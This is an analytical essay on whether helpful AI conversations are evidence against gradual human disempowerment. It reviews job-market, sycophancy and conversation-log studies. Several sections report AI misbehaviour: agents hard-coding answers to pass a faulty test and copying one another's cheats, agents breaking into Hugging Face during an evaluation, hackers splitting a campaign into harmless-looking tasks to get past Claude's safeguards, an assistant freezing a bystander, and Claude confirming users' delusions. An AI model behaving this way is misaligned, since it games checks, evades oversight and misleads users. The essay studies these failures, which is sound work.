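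There are good reasons to doubt that slow, society-wide failure requires AI to seek power. Clarke compares AI with electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and try to find fault with the research. They probably wouldn't switch the power off, even though the grid has no goals of its own. With AI, people could also lose the skills they needed to go back. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, people would have little reason to pay for medical and law schools to train humans.

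Clarke's example of farming is stronger because it happened. Early farmers may have been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, although researchers dispute some of the evidence. But farming could feed more people, and farming societies used their numbers to displace their neighbors. Their descendants couldn't easily return to hunting because they were too numerous and had lost many of the skills. So a change can be hard to reverse even when the technology behind it doesn't resist correction. A village that gave up farming while its neighbors continued would have been in a much weaker position than YouTube, which could change its own software.

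The farming example shows that a society can be stuck with a harmful arrangement for thousands of years without any power-seeking technology. It doesn't settle the matter, because farming made later improvements possible and people eventually became much healthier and richer. Someone who reserves "permanent" for losses that nobody could ever reverse can still say that permanent loss requires an opponent, but a loss lasting several thousand years would still be bad for the people living through it.

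Opposition also comes in degrees and can occur without a grand plan to take power. Clarke imagines an AI police service that tries to minimize the complaints it receives by the end of the day. It might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system could do more, such as cutting the funds for research into better targets. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, commented that economic and military competition pushes people toward such general systems because long-term planning is so valuable. If she is right, systems with more reason to seek power could replace narrow systems that optimize proxies. We would then learn little about the later systems by testing the narrow ones.

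### The reply from gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues would reject the claim about power-seeking more completely, since their thesis doesn't need AI systems with bad motives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges them on this point, arguing that the most convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control. People would no longer earn wages, but some would own capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful assistants whether they were about to lose power, and these people are few enough that they could probably agree to stop it. The post's guess is that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of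 power.

This is a serious objection to the claim that aligned AI could disempower everyone. It would matter less to most people, who would still have no influence if a few hundred executives and officials held it all. The definition of slow failure includes that outcome.

Kulveit replied in the comments that a lot depends on what "aligned" means. He agreed that the problem goes away if it means that AI does what all of humanity would want after careful reflection. He was using the word in a more ordinary sense, for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thought a government's AI would probably be aligned with the government as an institution rather than with whoever is formally in charge of it. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had a real say in what its predecessors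 collected and how the money was spent. Taxes are still collected in the king's name, but he no longer decides much about them.

Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose power through subtle drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The commenter thought the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others, which is close to the familiar story of AI catastrophe. This is a good objection to using kings as evidence that people lose power quietly. Kulveit's example still shows that someone can keep a title to money or office after losing control of it, which weakens the assumption that people will stay in charge because they own the capital.

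The commenter added that persuasion had played some part, since kings and aristocrats were sometimes sincerely convinced by writers who argued for giving more power to the people. AI could have a similar influence on culture, which worries Kulveit more than it worries his critic. The critic expects people to keep control of culture by choosing what to watch and buy. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want. He points out that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money have influenced Elon Musk's thinking, despite his enormous wealth.

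The most useful concession in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that there is a coherent way for people to lose control without power-seeking AI. In the strongest version of the thesis the post could build, about 20 companies compete to sell advanced AI. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so developers put less and less effort into making AI truthful. People adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control, and dismiss warnings as attacks on their own group. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are imperfectly aligned and use a growing share of resources for things that people don't value. The post makes this concession even though it describes some steps as unlikely, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and people in this future might live much longer.

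The optimist still has a different argument, also from the post. A halfway state, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, might not last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If those systems were cooperative enough, they would help make their successors more cooperative, and those successors would do the same for the next generation. Helpful AI today would then be evidence about the future as well as about AI's current motives, because it would make this good outcome more likely.

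But progress on alignment research is hard to measure, so the research could suffer from proxy failure too. The systems would have to do it well even when a merely plausible result would earn the same approval. Companies would also have to want more truthful assistants once researchers knew how to build them, and in the post's scenario they may not, because truthful systems tell customers things they don't like. So cooperative AI improves the odds, but an ordinary conversation shows only a small part of the cooperation this argument needs.

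A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. One participant wrote that technical plans for alignment are necessary but wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows what to do after they succeed. Another answered that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that helps people correct it and doesn't resist being changed or turned off. That would remove opposition from the AI, but whether it would solve the whole problem depends on what else corrigibility includes. A hammer factory with a working off switch on every robot still can't turn them off without losing business to a rival that keeps its own robots running.

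### The cost of a safe prediction

Helpful conversations with AI are not evidence for or against slow failure, because both optimists and people who expect slow failure predicted that AI would be helpful. There may be good reasons to believe in slow failure, but they have to come from elsewhere, such as arguments about competition or the history of institutions that stopped needing the people they served.

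A hypothesis that fits every observation loses more support. Suppose a version of slow failure made helpful, hostile and useless assistants equally likely. Seeing helpful ones would then cut a 20% belief in it to about 8%, because most of its probability was on outcomes that didn't happen. Its defenders can't avoid this by saying afterward that they expected helpful assistants. The probabilities of the three outcomes have to add up to 100%, so they can't all be 97%.

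A prediction of slow failure may be impossible to test if it leaves the timing open. In the simplified model of Kulveit and colleagues, for example, wages rise and then collapse. Unless someone specifies roughly how much automation comes before the collapse, both rising and falling wages are consistent with the model.

Jedlička also complains that gradual scenarios are underspecified, but his remedy makes this problem harder. He wants them to include how societies interpret and react to a new technology, so that a trend can branch, reverse or change abruptly. One of his examples is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that their bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Such scenarios are more realistic than a smooth slide into disempowerment, but they also allow for many more futures, and a theory that allows for more futures predicts less about any one of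 them. If warnings about AI led people to organize and prevent slow failure, the absence of failure wouldn't show that the warnings had been wrong.

More detailed scenarios have the opposite trade-off. In Kasirzadeh's 2025 scenario, which Jedlička also examines, manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and rights violations combine to cause an eventual collapse. A scenario that requires all of these harms is less likely to be true than one that requires only some of them. But it gives us more to check, and it would deserve more credit if the harms appeared and reinforced one another as described.

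Evidence can support the slow-failure hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose a development is 60% likely by a certain date if the hypothesis is true, but only 10% likely if a rival hypothesis is true. Someone who gave slow failure a 20% chance would raise that to 60% if the development happened by then, and lower it to 10% if it didn't.

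## Can every interaction go well and the total still go badly?

All of the slow-failure stories require that AI can do what each user wants while society gets worse. Similarly, one person who stands up at a football match gets a better view, but if everyone stands, they see no better than before and their legs get tired. Concluding that the whole crowd would see better by standing is an example of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part must be true of the whole.

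It is the same fallacy to assume that bad or selfish parts must make a bad whole. Markets are the standard counterexample. A baker may care only about her own income, but if she charges much more than her bread costs to make, her customers will go to a rival. Thousands of people looking after themselves can therefore keep a city fed. Similarly, an economy in which every AI system serves one self-interested customer could turn out well for nearly everyone.

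Sometimes good parts simply add up. If AI helps a million people fix their dripping taps, there are a million fewer dripping taps. The sum becomes harder when a conversation affects people who weren't part of it. These effects are called spillovers, and we can include them like this:

total effect = direct effects on users + spillovers onto other people

Spillovers can be good. A programmer who uses AI to fix free software helps everyone who runs it. But even if every user is satisfied, we still don't know the total effect of spillovers on other people.

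### A hundred applicants for ten jobs

Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Twenty of them have an AI write their applications, which raises their chances to 15%. They can now expect to get three of the jobs instead of two. That leaves seven jobs instead of eight for the other 80, whose chances fall to 8.75%. The spillover of one fewer job for everyone else cancels the direct effect of one more job for the users, so total employment doesn't change.

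All 20 conversations went well. In each one, the AI wrote a better application, which improved the user's chance of getting a job. A survey would make the AI look even more useful, because users would be getting jobs at about 1.7 times the rate of non-users. But part of that gap comes from harm to non-users, which would look like a benefit to users in the survey.

The non-users now have a good reason to start using AI. If it always gives a user the same advantage over a non-user, the chances change as follows:

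| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 8.75% |
| 50 | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 99 | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

The last person to start using AI raises their chance from 5.9% to 10%, so starting is sensible for them, as it was for everyone before them. Once all 100 use AI, each has the same chance as before anyone did. They have saved some time on writing, but employers may have lost a way to tell good applicants from bad ones.

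The example assumes there are always 10 jobs. That number could rise if AI helped employers find people they would otherwise have overlooked, or made workers so productive that firms wanted more of them. We would need labor-market data to know whether this is happening.

### A trial that counted the losers

Economists have measured this kind of displacement in a trial of a French employment program. From 2007 the government paid private agencies to give intensive job counseling to young graduates who had gone at least six months without stable work. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues tested the program on nearly 30,000 job seekers in 235 local labor markets (*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, 2013).

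The trial randomized both areas and individuals, whereas an ordinary trial would have offered counseling to some of the job seekers in each area and compared them with the rest. The researchers first drew lots to decide whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an area's eligible job seekers would get an offer, then picked the individuals at random. The areas with no offers showed how job seekers did when none of their competitors had extra help.

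According to a summary for policymakers by J-PAL, the economists' research network, job seekers who were offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than those in the same area who were not. But those who were not offered counseling were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas with no program. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came at the expense of job seekers in the same area who were not offered counseling. Those who were offered it were only about 0.4 points more likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas with no program, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

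In the most competitive job markets, people without an offer did 7.7 points worse than they would have in an area with no program. After a year, even the advantage of those with an offer had disappeared. Only 35% of people with an offer had enrolled, so some of the people who ended up worse off probably had an offer and didn't take it up.

The counseling may have been excellent. Someone who sat in on every session could not have seen the problem, and neither could someone who ran an ordinary trial.

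### Better applications and the same number of jobs

AI-written applications match the worked example more closely. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. They looked at about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the details of the job.

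Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, tailored job applications took effort to write, and workers who made the effort were more likely to do the job successfully. Employers were willing to pay more for these workers. Scoring one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved an application's chances as much as asking for about $26 less. By 2024 this had fallen to about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job successfully.

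Competition also increased, from an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT to 63 afterward, while employers filled almost the same share of jobs. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, almost exactly what we would expect if twice as many applications compete for the same number of jobs. AI may not be the only reason for the increase, because more people were also applying. The website's own AI writing tool produced 14% of the later applications, but the researchers couldn't see how many people had used ChatGPT.

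To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed written applications from the model. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to need higher pay and could no longer show that they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5%, but the combined benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%.

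The effects in the real market look milder. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the same website's introduction of its AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back by about 5%, though this result wasn't robust. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%. Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, and over the first five months the researchers found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages.

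So employers adapted when one signal stopped working. The signal they turned to favors established workers over newcomers, and it may be a poor replacement. According to Galdin and Silbert, the other things employers can see about a worker, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Even so, neither study found anything like a collapse. Many letters got better, but hiring overall didn't visibly improve or get worse.

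### Help at a bystander's expense

Job applicants compete because jobs are scarce. Space, meeting rooms and a colleague's attention are scarce too, and an assistant that secures them for its user may leave other people with fewer options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this bystander disempowerment and measures it in a simple computer game.

Their measure is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If moving left or right leads to different places, the person has some control. If they end up in the same place whatever they do, they have none. Formally, a person's empowerment is

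E = I(next three actions; resulting state)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's empowerment over a whole game is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

The game takes place on a five-by-five grid, where a user and a bystander each try to reach a goal square and boxes get in their way. The assistant can move boxes, and its training rewards it only for helping the user. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and trained assistants with two objectives. One assistant worked out where the user was going and helped them get there. The other tried to give the user as much control as possible over what happened next.

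The assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of layouts, depending on its objective and what it could do. Both extremes came from versions of the game in which the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns. The assistant that worked out the user's goal often froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user, and it disempowered them in 96% of layouts. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximized the user's control disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts. It already allowed for the bystander wandering about, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

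Some of the harm involved no interference. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for both people's control. This increased the bystander's control in about half of the layouts where the bystander had been losing it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did worse, and a company that sells assistants to users has no obvious reason to accept that.

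This setup is far from a real economy. The grid is so cramped that people can hardly avoid each other, and the bystander can't complain, offer to pay for a box to be moved, or get an assistant of their own. The percentages are shares of layouts and don't measure how much control the bystanders lost. They also depend on the comparison with an assistant that acts at random, and they don't estimate the share of real assistants that harm bystanders. The comparison between the two objectives is more informative, because both assistants were trying to help the user and one did far more damage to the bystander.

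### Agents that copy each other's cheating

In the cases discussed so far, each AI system behaves the same way whatever the others do. But putting systems into a group can also change their behavior, which is a separate reason tests of single systems might mislead us.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them using the same OpenAI model. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions told them not to cheat and to explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

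Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat that the automatic checker had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

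Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

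The timing of a warning mattered a lot. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed. After the same warning, 82% cheated if the checker had already accepted the cheat.

How agents behaved when working alone therefore didn't reliably predict how they would behave in a team, but a better test of single agents would have caught some of the problem. When Vaid added one sentence telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated with no teammate to copy. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating didn't always last either, since every agent in the large networks followed the rules on the next problem.

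These teams are closer to real AI use than the grid is, because companies do have agents write code together. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that an honest agent couldn't pass. Most real tasks have an honest solution, and a business whose software doesn't work usually hears about it from customers.

Agents have also influenced each other without a researcher planting anything. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Some reasoned that they should continue because other agents were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the group's hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have had less influence than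 it seems.

Anderson also describes a case that fits this question more closely, in which a hacking group got an espionage campaign past Anthropic's safeguards by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents. But the hackers intended the overall harm, whereas slow failure can happen without anyone intending it. It is still unclear how large numbers of agents will behave together in ordinary business, and Anthropic acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about it.

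### Couldn't helpful assistants fix this?

An optimist can accept that good interactions sometimes add up to a bad outcome and still expect AI to make things better, because people could ask their assistants what was going wrong. One critic of gradual disempowerment argued that powerful people wouldn't have to agree with one another to stop it. A shareholder who learns that a new way of running the company would leave her powerless has a strong selfish reason to vote against it.

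In the job example, good advice doesn't solve the applicants' problem. An honest assistant could explain that nobody gains once everyone uses AI, but it would still have to recommend using AI, because the last person without it has only a 5.9% chance. The employer can do more with the same information, such as replacing letters with a short paid task. Knowing the total is bad leads to a fix when someone has the power to change the rules and a reason to.

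Some fixes also need nearly everyone to take part. Another participant imagined companies racing to cut corners on AI oversight. In the scenario, half of the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to end the race, and the other half think the idea is stupid. The race continues, even though every assistant has done what its user wanted.

Kulveit first responds to the optimist by asking whose assistant it is and who shaped it. Companies and governments build advanced AI and decide what it is for, but the optimist's argument is most convincing if we each imagine an AI that faithfully represents us. By the time AI is capable enough to solve the problem, those organizations will have been using weaker AI for years and may already need people less. If so, the proposed solution would come from institutions that the problem had already changed.

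He illustrates this with a joke in which someone asks a wise assistant about the future. The assistant replies that people are gradually losing power and that the government needs drastic reform. It says it can't advise on how to bring about that reform, because doing so would be illegal and its government-aligned overseers are watching, and it offers mental health advice instead.

The joke is an exaggeration, since people in a democracy can legally discuss reforming the government. It is more accurate for an assistant provided by an employer. An employee who asked it how to stop the company from automating her department might get a polite answer but little help.

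Kulveit also thinks the critic overestimates how freely powerful people act. He thinks a chief executive or prime minister gets status and money from an institution and serves its interests in return, mostly without noticing. The critic still found it hard to believe that people with so much to lose would never ask for advice before their own organizations had misled them.

A defender of the thesis reduced the disagreement to a contest between two teams of people and AI systems, in which the team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but that its people would no longer run it.

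The critic answered that Team B's condition puts it at almost no disadvantage if alignment is solved, because its AI can seek power just as effectively and leave people to decide how to use that power. If alignment isn't solved, the disadvantage is large. The critic supposed that either team might start up to three months ahead, and that Team B spends a month on safety research with a 50% chance of success. Team B then has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and a one-in-six chance of finishing first with its people in charge. Without the delay and the risk of failure, it would have won half the time.

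The critic saw this as a one-time setback for Team B, and as a problem of misaligned AI rather than gradual disempowerment. The defender expected the setbacks to continue, because checking AI systems thoroughly would stay expensive and people would take days over decisions that a rival's AI could make in seconds. If the defender is right, Team B falls a little further behind every week. We can't tell who is right from today's helpful conversations, because they take users almost no time and nobody is competing to remove the user.

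### Leaving it to somebody else

Kulveit's broader complaint is that people answer the thesis by passing the problem to another area. When he explains that people might lose their economic power, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When he explains that a state might neglect citizens it doesn't need, they say culture and democratic institutions will prevent this. If he then describes how culture might drift away from human interests, they look for a solution in economics or government. Alignment researchers often leave the problem to future AI. He compares this to a shell game, in which the hard part is always under a different shell. He has found it especially common among experts in one of the areas.

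Each answer is reasonable, since governments do regulate economies and voters do influence governments. But if each institution is safe only while the others are, it doesn't follow that all of them are safe. Kulveit expects them to weaken together as they all depend less on people.

A shared cause can make several failures much more likely to happen together. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If one cause makes them all fail together, the chance is 20%.

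Relying on another institution can be a legitimate answer, though. Redistribution is part of a government's job, and a country with secure elections and a free press might keep both even if wages collapsed. Kulveit acknowledges that his evidence about how experts argue comes from his own conversations. That evidence can't show that the institutions would fail together.

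## What can records of conversations show about slow failure?

People who find today's AI reassuring mostly rely on their impressions of their own conversations. Records of conversations let outsiders judge what an AI wrote separately from whether the user liked it. Outsiders can then check whether approval and benefit diverge, as they must if proxy failure is under way. The records can't show what is happening to wages or elections.

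*Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of this kind, analyzed 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### How the study sorted conversations

The researchers were looking for situational disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds of distortion. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Reality distortion occurs when an AI leads the person to believe the forest is degraded scrubland, although it is home to endangered species. In value judgment distortion, the person knows the facts, but the AI pressures them into putting economic needs first, against their own values. In action distortion, the person is short of time and has the AI write a public comment, but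 the comment doesn't express their actual position.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterward, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls patients' access to medicine and much of what they know about their illness. The potential to disempower patients is always there, but a good doctor doesn't disempower them. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

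To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe.

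The approximate rates, from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it, were:

| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In severe cases of reality distortion, some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED". Others came to believe they were prophets, and Claude agreed. Claude mostly endorsed what users already believed and rarely made things up. In some severe cases of action distortion, it wrote long series of romantic messages for users to send, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this help and accepted it without argument, though some later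 regretted sending the messages.

These rates are rough. When a person labeled 50 conversations to check the ratings, Opus had given exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable for a matter of judgment, but it isn't precise enough for rare events. Opus gave only about 1,100 of the 110,233 conversations a severe rating for reality distortion. A false-alarm rate of 1% at that stage would account for all of them, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out a rate that low.

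There were errors in the other direction too. In a separate check, the first model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Signs of actual harm are also easy to miss, because a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. The safest reading is that severe cases are rare but probably do occur.

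### Which conversations, and when

An average over all conversations hides large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% for both health and "society and culture". The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Someone who uses Claude mostly for code could reasonably find it trustworthy and still know little about how it handles questions about relationships.

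The rate for software is low partly because the first model treated purely technical help as irrelevant. The study's definition of disempowerment also leaves out most loss of skill. In its example, a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS isn't disempowered, because GPS still gets them where they want to go. A company that can no longer understand its own software might therefore not be counted.

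The researchers also checked whether the problem was growing. They used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. People were discussing risky topics more often, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase.

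The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have been more abrupt. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

Better models could produce such a rise even if risky conversations became no more common. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 rated conversations are risky, and another 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a new model stops making those mistakes, the complaints disappear and the risky share rises from 1% to 1.4%. Anthropic also says that sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, has declined across generations of its models, which makes it less likely that the models got worse. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, and the trend on its own is weak evidence for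 slow failure.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Users of Claude.ai can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and across topics.

This finding matters more for slow failure than any of the rates. A thumbs-up is a proxy for benefit, but in this sample users gave one more often where the risk to them was greater. Positive ratings are therefore evidence that users approved, and we need separate evidence that they were better off.

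The finding doesn't prove that users like being harmed. Most of these conversations had only the potential for harm, and a frightened tenant who asks exactly what to write to a landlord may have good reason to be grateful for a script. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated more cautious answers. The users who chose to leave ratings may not be typical.

The cases with signs of actual harm are more revealing. Ratings were below average when there were signs of actual action distortion, but this result is partly circular because users' regret was often the sign that identified these cases. The low ratings therefore don't show that users generally notice their mistakes. The result for reality distortion doesn't have this problem. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. Someone who is convinced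 that their family is spying on them has no reason to give a low rating to an assistant that agreed.

High ratings for bad advice would be more dangerous if developers trained their models to earn them. Developers often train an assistant to score well with a preference model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would prefer. The researchers tested whether a standard preference model would steer Claude toward disempowering answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such answers. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the answers were disempowering.

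This is mixed evidence for the proxy-failure story. The preference model didn't make the problem worse, as training on raw user approval might have. It was trained to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so developers can use a better proxy than user approval. But it didn't reliably penalize disempowering answers, even though the prompts were designed to produce them.

### Experiments on flattery

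Unlike records of conversations, experiments can establish what would have happened if the AI had answered differently, because researchers decide at random who gets which kind of AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery was. Across 11 models from several companies, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

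In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Some got an AI that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that disapproved. Those who got the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. As in the Claude data, the less careful answers were more popular, but here people had been assigned to the two AIs at random.

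In another of the experiments, participants read identical replies that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected their judgment as much as the person's did.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral AI, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral comparison. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies used different measures, but this result suggests that flattery alone may have a weaker effect than Cheng and colleagues' comparison implies.

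The main experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often while considering a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship. The flattered group felt more understood by their AI and rated the conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They didn't spend less time with other people, and their general mood was no different.

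The researchers think the AI had raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for the flattered group. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

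An effect of 0.19 points on one seven-point scale is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over several years. Users would also find it very hard to notice. They complained about crude flattery before OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT, but they are unlikely to tell an AI company that they find their friends a little less satisfying.

### A month with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

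By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialized slightly less. All of them used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused these changes instead. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they socialized less. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores, but participants chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

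The comparison between topics is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned topics at random. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. So the trial doesn't support the simple claim that personal conversations with AI are bad for people.

A newer analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer change in whether people said they wanted to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people with personal topics, the AI share rose by 11.6 points and the human share fell by 10.3. Both shares barely changed among people with impersonal topics.

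A month of personal conversations therefore seems to have made people more willing to confide in AI and less interested in confiding in other people, though most still preferred a human. The trial recorded stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to, and greater willingness to use AI could be an improvement for someone with nobody to talk to. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of companion chatbots predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people, but its participants had chosen to use the chatbots themselves.

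People act on what AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants who talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. It also cites evidence that people are less likely to follow AI advice when the reasons for it are poor. According to *Who's in Charge?*, neither Luettgau's trial nor a similar one found any lasting benefit to well-being. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people can like an AI's help without being better off for it, but they aren't evidence of severe harm to the average user.

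### What large numbers add

Even at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day (an illustrative figure) would have about 77,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. That would be a good reason to improve how chatbots respond to people in distress.

A count of these conversations would double if twice as many people used the chatbot, even if courts and elections worked as before, so it wouldn't measure institutional failure. It also wouldn't show how many people were involved, since one troubled user can have many such conversations.

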